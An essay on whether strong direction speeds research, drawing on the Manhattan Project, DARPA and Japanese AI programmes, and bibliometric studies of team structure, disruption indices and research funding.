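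The work on implosion hardly changed the date of the first bomb. The uranium gun bomb, which the scientists trusted enough to use without a full test, destroyed Hiroshima three weeks after the implosion test. Implosion did increase the supply of bombs. By the end of 1945 Hanford could produce enough plutonium for a new bomb about every ten days, while Oak Ridge had made enough uranium for only three or four bombs in total. Nobody in July 1944 could have known that the uranium would arrive in time, so the decision was still a good one.

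Ord suggests that if physicists had discovered the problem with reactor plutonium at the beginning, they might have given up on plutonium because implosion looked so difficult. A well-informed director might then have dropped an approach that turned out to work.

### Would the centrifuge have saved a year?

The most serious criticism of Groves concerns the centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall, leaving the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235. Centrifuges are now the cheapest way to enrich uranium, and Ord says they became about 50 times as efficient as the wartime methods.

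The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford claims that Groves delayed the bomb by about a year by preferring gaseous diffusion to the centrifuge in 1942. In Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, he attributes the argument to Teller. He says that another six months would "without question" have solved the centrifuge's engineering problems, and that the United States would then have had a bomb in spring 1944. Benford's father-in-law, Karl Cohen, did the calculations for the wartime centrifuge.

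Historians support part of this. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes Scott Kemp's research on how the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe and his colleagues made centrifuges reliable in the early 1950s, while they were prisoners in the Soviet Union. They balanced the spinning tube on the tip of a needle, held it loosely so that it could spin about its own centre instead of shaking, and drove it with electromagnetic fields. Engineers had known all these techniques before the war. Kemp concluded that the wartime centrifuge failed because it had a poor basic design that nobody developed fully.

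The project had other reasons for confidence. In *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project*, Reed found from Army documents that by early 1944 engineers had tested a full-scale prototype centrifuge at close to production speed, and that smaller units had separated uranium nearly as well as theory predicted.

However, making a bomb required far more than a working centrifuge. The Department of Energy's *Centrifuges* gives the estimates planners had in 1942. A plant making 1 kilogram of very pure uranium-235 a day would need 40,000 to 50,000 centrifuges, and one making 100 grams a day would need 6,000. The manufacturer, Westinghouse, said it could deliver 1,000 a month, starting six months after an order.

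Those figures provide a check on Benford's date. If Groves had ordered the smaller plant in November 1942 and every machine had worked, Westinghouse would have delivered the last one around November 1943. The uranium bomb needed roughly 70 kilograms, which takes 700 days at 100 grams a day, so the material would have been ready in autumn 1945. The larger plant would have been even slower, because 40,000 centrifuges take more than three years to make at 1,000 a month.

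Benford could answer that a wartime government would have hired more manufacturers, or that centrifuges could have fed the electromagnetic plant with partly enriched uranium. Both are possible, but saving a year would still have required solving the design problem, hugely increasing production and starting up smoothly, all within about eighteen months. Popp and colleagues say the modern centrifuge also depended on years of work on materials. Centrifuges might have saved a year, but this is unproven, and "without question" is much too strong.

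Groves's decision against the centrifuge looks reasonable given what he knew. In autumn 1942 the experimental centrifuge was separating only 60 per cent as much as theory predicted, so even the smaller plant might have needed 25,000 machines. The motors, shafts and bearings of Westinghouse's model had failed repeatedly. Limited research continued until Groves ended it in January 1944.

Wellerstein's criticism is more convincing than Benford's. The project tried many methods, but it usually gave each one to a single laboratory under one eminent scientist. This protected Groves against choosing the wrong method, but not against a good method failing because its lead scientist started with the wrong design. The centrifuge went to Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia, so work on the whole method stalled when his design did. A second team with a different design would have cost very little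 compared with the factories.

The history of the centrifuge also shows the risk of picking favourites early. In 1941 the centrifuge received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion. By 1944 the project's leaders had abandoned it and were hurrying to build a plant for thermal diffusion, a method they had left out at the start.

### Who deserves the credit

Before Groves, the American programme spent three years under a committee led by Lyman Briggs and progressed very slowly. When the British sent Briggs a report showing that a bomb was feasible, he filed it without showing it to his scientists. The Australian physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, then told the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results himself. This suggests that a bad leader can delay research considerably, but it is harder to show how much a good one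 can speed it up.

The timing doesn't show how much of the Manhattan Project's improvement was due to Groves. Ord calls his appointment a major turning point, and the change was dramatic, but Groves arrived in the same month that the project received the highest wartime priority for materials. Spending also rose from about $15 million in three years to $1.8 billion in the next three. Ord warns that his list of influential people is subjective and favours those whose actions happened to have large effects.

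The budget suggests that Groves mattered most to the engineering. By Ord's figures, Oak Ridge took 60 per cent of the money and Hanford 20 per cent, while Los Alamos and all other research and development together took 8 per cent. About two-thirds of the total went on construction. Groves's ability to get land, contractors and materials quickly therefore applied to most of the project, and nearly all of that part was engineering. In *Groves and the Scientists*, Goldberg (1995) writes that Groves regarded the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many critical parts.

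The research mattered more than its share of the spending suggests, because scientists cost little but were scarce. Many of the best had fled Hitler, and no manager could have trained replacements in three years. Oppenheimer deserves more credit than Groves for how quickly these people solved the problems at Los Alamos. But neither man can take credit for fission, the chain reaction or Frisch and Peierls's calculation, and without these results Groves would have had nothing to build, even with his budget.

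### The German project as a comparison

Germany had excellent physicists and started early, but it did not even complete a working reactor. Physics Today's *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube* attributes this to competition for resources, personal rivalries and ineffectual scientific management. Germany therefore looks like a test of what happens without a strong leader.

Popp and colleagues think this misdescribes the project, because Germany never started a bomb programme that could fail. The uranium project had about 10 million marks, while the V-2 rocket had about 2 billion. Unlike Frisch and Peierls, nobody in Germany worked out how a bomb would function, and no official asked for such a study. Without one, the authorities had no basis for spending more. Popp and colleagues think a determined programme begun by mid-1940 might just have produced a few plutonium bombs, but consider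 this very unlikely.

The two countries differed in money, bombing, equipment and the number of scientists, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of leadership. The comparison does illustrate how a director can help basic research by insisting that somebody answer an important question everyone is ignoring. A few days of theoretical work might have changed the German government's decision. But a director has to know that the question is worth asking, and in Britain two physicists had asked it without a director telling them to.

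Even apparent mistakes in the research are hard to judge. Ord repeats the traditional story that German physicists wrongly measured how well graphite works in a reactor and never checked the result. Popp and colleagues reply that the measurement was correct for the impure graphite the Germans had, so choosing heavy water instead was sound.

### How Polaris differed

The US Navy's Polaris programme, which developed a submarine-launched nuclear missile, is another favourite example of successful management. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* argues that Polaris and the Manhattan Project were less alike than their reputations suggest. Polaris's managers concentrated on controlling the design process, while the Manhattan Project's managers explored several solutions at once because they could not foresee the problems they would face.

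The difference came from what each group knew at the start. Polaris engineers had hard problems, but they understood the design well enough to divide it into parts and track them. The programme became known for PERT, a technique for listing every task, estimating how long it will take and recording which other tasks have to finish first, so that managers can see which delays will hold up the missile. PERT is a formal version of Musk's search for the limiting factor. It would have been little use to Oppenheimer in July 1944, because one measurement had just made much of his task list worthless.

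Later managers mostly copied the controlled approach. Lenfle and Loch argue in *Lost Roots* that project management came to mean carrying out moderately new projects with a clear mission. According to Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management*, which quotes Lenfle and Loch, experienced project managers in their seminars react with distaste when they hear how the bomb project worked. People who call for a Manhattan Project today may therefore imagine a strict schedule under a commanding general, but the project's leaders kept several options open and repeatedly revised their plans.

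### Objections to the comparison with AI

Martin and Halina object in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the hard scientific work was complete before the project began, whereas nobody understands the principles of intelligence. They are right about the basic nuclear physics, but the project still had to do hard scientific work on implosion, little of which was nuclear physics.

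Their second objection is stronger. The builders of the bomb had a clear technical goal, and the first test showed that they had succeeded. Researchers do not agree on what would count as artificial general intelligence, so a director could not be sure which results were bringing it closer.

They also point out that the war brought an unusual number of experts together to pursue one goal, while today's AI researchers work for competing companies. The fear of a Nazi bomb made people accept secrecy, isolation and waste they would otherwise have resisted. Some of the speed that admirers credit to Groves probably came from that fear. The remaining objection, that nobody would spend as much on AI, no longer holds, given Patel's estimate of AI investment.

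*Manhattan project for aligned AI* (van Merwijk, 2022) considers a crash programme to build advanced AI that reliably does what people intend. Van Merwijk was sceptical that even 40 highly motivated top scientists with ample money could solve the problem in a few years, because conceptual progress is hard to divide among people. A commenter replied that the bomb scientists had been in a far better position, because once they knew the critical mass and how fast a plant could separate uranium, they could calculate when they would have enough for a bomb.

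For example, a plant that makes 1 kilogram of fissile material a day takes 70 days to make 70 kilograms. Groves's scientists could narrow down the critical mass by experiment. AI researchers still don't know how low a model's error must go, so they cannot calculate how long it will take to get there.

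## How government AI programmes fared under loose and tight direction

Governments tried to build intelligent machines long before today's AI companies, and their managers had no clear technical target comparable to the critical mass needed for an atomic bomb. Three programmes differed in how tightly managers controlled the research. The computing office that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, opened in 1962 left a few favoured laboratories largely to themselves. Japan's Fifth Generation project (1982 to 1992) and DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative (1983 to 1993) each started with a plan for the whole effort.

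| | Computing office | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Computers that people could use directly and share | Computers with human-like intelligence | Machine intelligence, starting with three military systems |
| Who chose the approach | Mostly the laboratories | The planners, at the start | DARPA managers and their contractors |
| Number of approaches | Several | One main approach | Several kinds of computer, but mostly one way of reasoning |
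| Result | Shared computers, graphics and networks, with slower progress in AI | Better computer technology in Japan, but no lead over the US | Better parallel computers and speech recognition, but no general intelligence |

### Licklider's office

The computing office's first director was J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who expected people and computers to think better together than either could alone. He funded time-sharing, which lets many people use one large computer at once and get quick replies. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes an office with a director, a few programme managers and one or two secretaries, which often approved proposals within weeks. Most of the money went to MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon, recalled that his group described its plans only "in sort of general terms". Once the money arrived,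 he said, "we did what we thought was right with it".

Licklider still had strong opinions. He chose the goals and the laboratories, and he recruited Ivan Sutherland to promote computer graphics in the same way. Like Kelly at Bell Labs, he decided much more about the goal, the people and the money than about the method.

The office's most famous product, the ARPANET computer network, owed more to pressure from above. Larry Roberts came to the agency in 1966 to connect the computers at its research centres, so that they could share machines instead of each needing its own. The researchers were unenthusiastic because they feared that a network would take up their time and their scarce computing power. One of them, Wesley Clark, suggested having separate machines handle the messages. Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain had independently thought of packet switching, which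 breaks a message into pieces, sends them by whatever routes are free and reassembles them at the other end. Roberts combined these ideas and hired a company to build the network, which connected its first four sites in 1969.

Roberts is a good example of a leader speeding up a project, since the laboratories did not want a network and would probably not have built one on their own. But most of the method came from other people, and Davies had also built a small prototype, so packet switching would have arrived without Roberts. He expected researchers to use the network to share computers, but they mostly used it to send e-mail.

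Loose funding also paid for work that stalled. AI took longer to produce useful results than time-sharing, graphics or networks did. The office supported ILLIAC IV, an early computer with many processors. It was the fastest in the world until it shut down in 1981, but it was extremely hard to program. The funding system also depended on a small circle of people. Licklider apparently reviewed MIT's proposal for a large computing project alone before sending it to the agency's director for approval, and he later went to MIT to run the project.

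### When DARPA asked for milestones

George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, thought AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". He asked six questions about every proposal, including what was new about it, how anyone would measure success and what the intermediate tests would be. Under Heilmeier, basic research fell from about 60 per cent of the computing office's spending to about 40 per cent. By all accounts he forced some useful reforms.

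DARPA also stopped supporting speech recognition, which had missed its targets. Two or three years later, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and MIT concluded that the sounds of speech were far easier to analyse than people had thought. DARPA returned to the field in the 1980s. By 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognised 1,000 words in real time with over 90 per cent accuracy, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Heilmeier's questions were sensible, but a missed target is weak evidence that an approach will fail when nobody knows how hard the next step is.

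### Japan's bet on logic

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project in October 1981. Its planners wanted computers with human-like intelligence within ten years, largely for translating between languages. They committed early to logic programming, which they intended to run on special parallel machines with many processors.

In logic programming, a person writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them, whereas in ordinary programming the person writes out the steps for the computer to follow. For example, given the facts that Aiko lives in Kobe and that Kobe is in Japan, and the rule that anyone who lives in a city lives in that city's country, the computer can conclude that Aiko lives in Japan. Logic programming seemed well suited to parallel machines because different processors can follow different chains of reasoning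 at the same time.

The number of possible chains grows extremely fast as they get longer. If ten rules could apply at every step, there are 10 billion chains of ten steps. In 1983, American planners put the speed of logic machines at 10,000 inferences a second and hoped for 100 million by 1990. If each chain took one inference, the slower machine would need more than eleven days to try them all, and the faster one less than two minutes. But the faster machine would also need more than eleven days to try every chain of fourteen steps. Making the hardware 10,000 times faster therefore lets it search chains only four steps longer in the same time, unless somebody finds a way to tell which chains are worth following.

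Roland and Shiman conclude that the project contributed significantly to Japan's computer technology but did not put Japan ahead of the United States, whose lead in AI and software grew over the same decade. Some American researchers thought the Japanese had chosen the wrong approach from the start. A programme that commits to one approach has few alternatives if that approach is wrong, however well it is managed. But a looser programme might not have done much better, since Americans who relied on written rules had similar problems. The project may have had its greatest effect in Washington, where fear of Japan helped persuade Congress to fund Strategic Computing.

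### Two plans for Strategic Computing

Strategic Computing cost just over $1 billion, or about $100 million a year. The idea came from Robert Kahn, who then directed DARPA's computing office. He thought that computer chips, computer design and AI were all ready for major advances, and that university researchers had too little money to make them. Kahn did not want to forecast the results in detail, which he compared to asking Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before they set out.

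Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, doubted that he could sell such an open-ended plan to Congress. He wanted products and dates, so the plan of October 1983 included three military systems:

- a vehicle for the Army that could drive itself across country
- a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force, which would advise pilots in flight
- a battle management system to help naval commanders plan.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes the systems in the plan as "intended to appeal to the military services". Cooper expected these systems to drive the research, while Kahn expected the research to show which systems were possible. The plan included both ideas but never reconciled them.

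The vehicle was to travel 50 kilometres at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The planners calculated that its computer would need about 6,500 rules and have to apply 7,000 a second, while existing programs had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. Nobody had built such a vehicle, so the planners could not know whether 6,500 rules would be enough. Planners can write a detailed list of tasks without knowing whether completing it would solve the problem. DARPA's plan appeared to meet the first of Levin and Maas's signs of readiness, a list of sub-problems, yet they think the agency misjudged how close it was to its goal.

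### The vehicle and its demonstrations

Martin Marietta, the aerospace company that built the vehicle, had to demonstrate it at regular intervals. In May 1985 it drove itself along about a kilometre of road in just under 18 minutes, roughly walking pace. DARPA claimed this was 100 times faster than any autonomous vehicle had driven before. The next demonstration was due six months later.

The vehicle used a camera to find the edges of the road, and its performance changed with the light. Shadows, dirt, patches of new asphalt and, in autumn, low sun glinting off pebbles in the road surface interfered with its detection of the edges. Researchers at the University of Maryland wrote one program after another. The first worked in the laboratory but not on the road, and the second worked only on flat ground. The third handled hills but not bends, and the fourth handled bends but ran too slowly.

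The demonstrations made it harder to find a general solution. Martin's engineers concentrated on whatever the next demonstration required, and a subcontractor's obstacle-avoidance program was so specialised that the company could not test it in a car park. The engineers ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, so university researchers had little chance to test their own ideas on the vehicle. Each demonstration also required more speed, which forced Martin to neglect research best done slowly, such as how to divide an image into its parts.

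Short deadlines, which are central to Musk's methods, probably slowed the research here. A failed rocket test usually teaches engineers something they need for the next rocket, but Martin could pass a demonstration with a shortcut that was useless for cross-country driving. The demonstrations also had a political purpose, because visible progress helped keep Congress and the armed services interested.

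The vehicle never met its targets, and the project ended early. Carnegie Mellon's research vehicles, the NavLabs, outlasted it. By the time Roland and Shiman wrote, the NavLabs could do far more than any self-driving vehicle of 1983, but less than the planners had promised.

### Expert systems

The military systems relied heavily on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying rules that people have collected and written down. MYCIN, an early program for medical diagnosis, took twenty person-years to reach 475 rules. At that rate, the 30,000 rules that Strategic Computing's planners hoped for would have taken more than 1,200 person-years.

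DARPA paid two Californian start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop general-purpose tools for building expert systems. Each tool was to be something like an expert system without the knowledge, so that users could add rules for any subject. Both companies produced useful software, but neither got all the planned features to work together.

DARPA funded two companies that Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford had helped to create, and both assumed that one tool could serve very different subjects. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, doubted this. He thought expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks, not through any general principle, and he refused to extend either company's funding. If he was right, funding two companies in parallel gave DARPA very little protection, because both would fail for the same reason.

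Expert systems for particular jobs did better. The battle management project produced two useful planning and analysis systems for the Navy. Another program, which planned the loading of military transport, reportedly helped enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything the initiative spent on AI, though that claim is hard to check.

The pilot's associate came close to working. In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated a version in a simulated cockpit, where it dealt with a stuck fuel valve and made a new mission plan when the situation changed. It took three hours to calculate half an hour of flight. Its managers had expected this and were counting on faster computers to close the gap. Good Science Project says computers improved about as fast as the planners had hoped, but the project still ended without a finished product. Slow hardware therefore probably doesn't fully explain that outcome.

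### Where Strategic Computing succeeded

The initiative's clearest success was in parallel computing. Most computers of the time did all their work on one processor, and designers were approaching the limit of how quickly signals could travel between it and the memory. A parallel computer divides a problem among many processors.

Stephen Squires, who managed this work, supported several designs. He started new ideas on small budgets, which he increased as designers showed that their machines worked and that they could build larger ones, much as Klein and Nelson had recommended. Squires also managed "by fiat", in Roland and Shiman's words, so he combined strong direction with support for several approaches at once. Several of the machines went into practical use, including Intel's Touchstone and Thinking Machines' Connection Machine.

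Squires's record was not perfect. The machines were very hard to program for most purposes, and Thinking Machines later filed for bankruptcy. He lost his post in 1993, partly because critics accused him of favouritism.

Speech recognition met or exceeded its 1983 goals. Researchers reduced spoken English to 48 basic sounds plus silence, and their programs calculated how likely each stretch of a recording was to be each sound. "Right" and "write" sound the same, so the programs also used statistics on which words tend to occur together. These methods avoided much of the work that held back expert systems, because nobody had to write a separate rule for every case.

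The initiative also trained people and gave them equipment. DARPA paid for a service that let researchers and students design a chip, submit it electronically and receive the finished chip within weeks. Conrad Bock, who joined IntelliCorp after a master's degree, said his work there gave him the equivalent of a PhD education.

Bowen points out in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no money while Strategic Computing was spending huge sums on AI. He wonders what would have happened if the initiative had supported networking instead. But Berners-Lee needed little money partly because the internet already existed, and Kahn had helped design its basic rules at DARPA in the 1970s.

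### What happened to neural networks

Strategic Computing's 1983 plan named four branches of AI and four kinds of computer to develop. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, were not among them.

Neural networks had been out of favour for more than a decade. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book about the simplest kind of neural network. Roland and Shiman cite the writer Daniel Crevier, who thought the book brought American research in the field "to a virtual halt".

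The simplest networks do have a serious weakness. Suppose a unit has two inputs, and each is either 0 or 1. The unit multiplies them by two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the results, and switches on if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. No choice of numbers will make it switch on when exactly one input is 1:

- It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so *t* cannot be negative.
- It must switch on for either input alone, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than *t*.
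- But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is also greater than *t*, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1.

A network with an extra layer of units can do this task, so the result justified looking beyond the simplest networks but not abandoning neural networks altogether.

Minsky and Papert worked at one of the laboratories that DARPA funded most generously. Critics of the agency's computing office argued that concentrating money in a few laboratories allowed the opinions held there to crowd out other ideas across the country. That may have happened to neural networks, but slow computers and the lack of a good way to train larger networks could also explain why people lost interest.

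The idea of neural networks survived without a place in DARPA's main plans. In the late 1980s a revival called "the new connectionism", which modelled computers on the connections between brain cells, influenced Strategic Computing for a time. It became less prominent before the initiative ended, and neural networks did not dominate AI until after 2012. A director who had picked them in 1985 would have been right, but would have had to defend the choice for more than 25 years.

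### Direction, hardware and timing

A simple comparison of the three programmes would be unfair to the two with detailed plans, which attempted something much harder than time-sharing or a network. Roland and Shiman cite an estimate that the human brain can perform 10¹⁸ operations a second, compared with about 20 million for a computer at the end of the 1970s. Strategic Computing's planners wanted to make computers 1,000 to 10,000 times faster, which would still have left them at least five million times slower than the brain. Such estimates are very uncertain, but no manager could have closed such a large gap in ten years.

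*ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, also suggests that many of the goals were premature. Self-driving vehicles support this explanation, because DARPA returned to the problem in the 2000s with a series of races called the Grand Challenges, which led to much more capable cars.

Strategic Computing is also a poor test of a single strong leader, because it never had one for long. DARPA hired Lynn Conway to run the initiative, but she, Kahn and Cooper all left within months of each other in 1985. DARPA had seven directors during the programme, one of them acting. Roland and Shiman describe at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted, and budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 disrupted the programme further. These repeated changes in direction probably caused some of what looks like a failure of tight direction.

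The projects within Strategic Computing make a better comparison, because they shared an agency, a decade and many managers. Speech recognition met its goals and the planning programs built for particular users worked, but computer vision and the general-purpose tools fell short. The vehicle's demonstrations may explain part of the difference, but differences between the problems probably explain more. Researchers could check whether a speech program had recognised a word, and could improve the program with more recordings. A vision program that worked on one road might fail on another, or on the same road at a different time of day.

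This fits the view that the value of direction depends on the problem. But a leader has to judge which problems are ready before anyone knows the results, and in 1983 expert systems and vision looked the most promising.

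## What studies of research teams and funding have measured

Strategic Computing changed directors so often, and lost so much of its budget, that nobody can tell how much its management style mattered. Every project has peculiarities like these. Sociologists and economists have tried to avoid this problem by comparing millions of scientific papers and the careers of hundreds of scientists.

### Who leads on a scientific paper

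Many journals require authors to state what each of them did. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, collected 89,575 of these statements from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. Certain activities tended to go together. Someone who conceived a study often also designed it, supervised others, interpreted the results or wrote the paper, so they counted people who did these things as leading authors. People who only collected data, ran experiments, commented or helped in other ways counted as support. The measure of hierarchy is then

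L-ratio = leading authors ÷ all authors

A team of ten with two leading authors has an L-ratio of 0.2. Teams with low ratios are "tall", or hierarchical, and teams with high ratios are "flat".

Most papers carry no such statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict authors' roles from information such as career length and earlier publications. They applied it to 16.4 million papers from 1950 to 2015. About four in five of its labels were right. The predicted ratios correlated at 0.66 with the reported ones, so they accounted for about 44% of the variation between teams.

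Flat teams were more likely than tall, hierarchical ones to write very novel papers and less likely to develop existing ideas. Other scientists cited flat teams' papers less in the first ten years but more after twenty. Leading authors published more papers on tall teams than on flat ones, while supporting authors published fewer. The head of a hierarchical laboratory can therefore look very productive, and the laboratory's work gets attention sooner.

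To test whether flat teams simply attract more original people, Xu and colleagues compared the same scientist on different teams, allowing for team size, career ages and grants, and the pattern remained. But a scientist may choose a flat team for an open-ended question and a tall one for a large data-collection job, in which case the type of question would explain both the team's structure and its results. Xu and colleagues accept that the causes are unclear.

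The result may also depend on who counts as a leader. *Not Just Large* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Zhao and others that counted only the people who conceived and designed the research as leaders. By that definition, flatter teams seemed less disruptive. Teams may do best when a few people frame the question and many help to supervise, interpret and write up the work. If so, a firm leader could be compatible with a flat team, but neither analysis tested that combination.

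Even the ratio is hard to measure. Xu and colleagues report averages of 0.43 for *PLOS ONE* and 0.45 for *PNAS*. Liu and colleagues used the same list of leading activities on 150,817 papers from *PNAS* and seven PLOS journals, including *PLOS ONE*. Half of the papers from outside China, Japan and South Korea had ratios above 0.75. The two groups' programs probably processed the statements differently.

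The statements may also be inaccurate, since a senior author often decides their content. In *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, Pei, Yang and Wu (2025) used the source files of 1.6 million papers to infer who wrote each part. Scientists who use LaTeX, a typesetting language, often define personal shortcuts for symbols and reuse them for years, so a shortcut can help identify who wrote a passage. First authors had worked more on methods and results, and last authors, who are usually senior, more on introductions and discussions. That fits the idea that senior scientists frame the question and junior ones test it. However, Pei and colleagues could check their method against actual editing records for only two papers.

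Shared leadership seems to help when the leaders know different things. In *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 273,109 papers from 76 large facilities, such as particle accelerators. Visiting scientists bring the research question to these facilities, and staff scientists know the equipment. Papers were more novel when staff were co-authors, especially when they shared the lead, and novelty was highest when neither group dominated. Newcomers' papers were much more novel even if staff only took part, but experienced visitors benefited only when staff helped to lead. This is again a correlation, and staff may prefer to join the most interesting projects.

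### Turning new ideas into numbers

All these findings depend on a formula for originality. Xu and colleagues measured novelty from the topic keywords attached to each paper. A program learned which keywords usually appear together and gave a paper a higher score if its combination was unusual. These scores agreed fairly well with those from an older method that looks for unusual combinations in a paper's references. Neither method can distinguish a combination that is rare because nobody had thought of it from one that is rare because it is useless.

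Disruption is about what happens after publication. If later scientists cite a paper and ignore the work it was based on, the paper has presumably replaced that work. If they cite both, it has developed the earlier work. The usual index is

*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

where *F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. The index runs from −1 for pure development to 1 for pure disruption.

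Suppose 50 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite it along with one of its references, and 30 cite only the references. The index is (50 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.3. Now suppose the new paper had also cited a popular textbook. Twenty of the first 50 papers cite the textbook too, so they move to the second group, and another 900 papers cite the textbook but not the new paper, which raises the third group from 30 to 930. The index becomes (30 − 40) ÷ 1,000, or −0.01, so one extra reference has changed the score from fairly disruptive to neutral.

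### Small teams and large teams

The best-known result from this index is that small teams produce more disruptive work, while large teams tend to develop existing ideas. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) reported it in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, which analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. *Nature* published the final version in 2019. As teams grew from one person to fifty, disruption fell by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software. Lone authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 per cent by citations, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the top 5 per cent by disruption.

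When Wu and colleagues compared the same scientist on small and large teams and controlled for subject, nearly two-thirds of the effect of team size remained. However, among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from major government agencies, they found that those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. Reviewers may have chosen cautious proposals, applicants may have written cautious ones, or the teams may have felt bound to do what they had promised. If the last explanation is right, the freedom to change plans matters more than team size.

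Other researchers doubt that larger teams are less disruptive. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023), by Alexander Petersen and two colleagues, argues that the index falls as reference lists get longer, and large teams cite more references. An analyst who ignores this will attribute to team size a drop in the index that comes from longer reference lists. When Petersen's group adjusted for references and citations, larger teams scored as slightly more disruptive.

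Lin, Li and Wu (2025) repeated that calculation in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*. They got the same answer when they counted only citations from the first five years, but small teams were ahead again when they counted citations over ten years or more. They think small teams' best work takes longer to catch on. If so, a leader who judges research after five years would undervalue that work.

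The argument resumed in October 2026 with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026), a study of 47 million papers. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were about as short as those of lone authors, then recalculated the disruption index. Larger teams then scored as more disruptive, whether citations were counted for two years or thirty. Deleting real references also changes what the index measures, so Huang and Xie treat the result as a check on the index and don't claim that adding authors causes disruption.

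Huang and Xie also proposed a replacement index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores. They tested it on six collections of acclaimed papers. Given a random Nobel-winning paper and a random ordinary one, the old index ranks the winner higher 73 per cent of the time, and the new index does so 98 per cent of the time. On the new index, average disruption rises from 0.19 for lone authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

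Lin, Yang and Wu soon replied with *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), which showed that the new measure can hardly give a much-cited paper a low score. Suppose 1,000 papers cite a study, and one of its references has only 100 citations. Even if all 100 of those papers also cite the study, the score for that reference is (900 − 100) ÷ 1,000, or 0.8. Most references have few citations, so they raise the average.

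Their example is a Nobel-winning experiment that made sodium atoms condense into a single quantum state, soon after another group did the same with rubidium. The experiment clearly built on the rubidium work, yet the old index gives it −0.55. The new index gives it +0.61 because the experiment scores highly against minor references. Large teams' papers also receive more citations on average, which could explain why they score higher on the new measure.

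In their reply, Lin and colleagues compared papers with equal numbers of references and found that teams were more likely than lone authors to write strongly developmental ones. This doesn't show that teams write fewer strongly disruptive papers, and by Lin and colleagues' own count, Nobel-winning papers are unusually common at both extremes. The two sides also disagree about whether the old index falls as reference lists lengthen, perhaps because they used different samples. It is still uncertain which size of team is more disruptive.

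This uncertainty weakens part of the case for flat teams, because Xu and colleagues measured development with the same index, reversed. Their results on novelty and long-term citations don't depend on the index. The uncertainty matters more for Kamal and Baten's *Beginner's Charm* (2025), which found that among 29 million articles, teams with a larger share of first-time authors were more disruptive. That would be a reason to hire newcomers, unless these teams scored higher only because newcomers cite fewer papers.

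### Long grants and short ones

In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them, which built on his earlier work. They advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He received the grant but spent most of his effort on the third project. Within four years he had strong evidence that it would work, and the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had not followed their advice. He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

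Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tell this story and then test whether it is typical. They compared NIH grants with support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research organisation:

| | NIH grant | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| What the funder chooses | A project with stated results | A person, who may change projects |
| Usual length | Three to five years | Five years, usually renewed at least once |
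| Early failure | Renewal is unlikely | The first review is lenient |
| If support ends | The money stops | Two more years of funding |

HHMI is lenient at first, but its second review depends much more on results. This follows Manso's theory that people explore most when their employer forgives early failure and rewards long-term success.

According to the blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), the study followed 73 scientists until 2006, all of whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI picks scientists who are already outstanding, so comparing them with average grant holders would be unfair. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared them with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, and gave more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI group.

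The HHMI scientists published 39 per cent more papers than expected from that comparison, and 96 per cent more in the most cited 1 per cent. They also published 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Because their total output was higher by a similar proportion, flops made up about the same share of their work as of the prize winners' work. Azoulay and colleagues take the flops as a sign of riskier research, but the scientists' shift to new topics and more novel keywords is better evidence of exploration.

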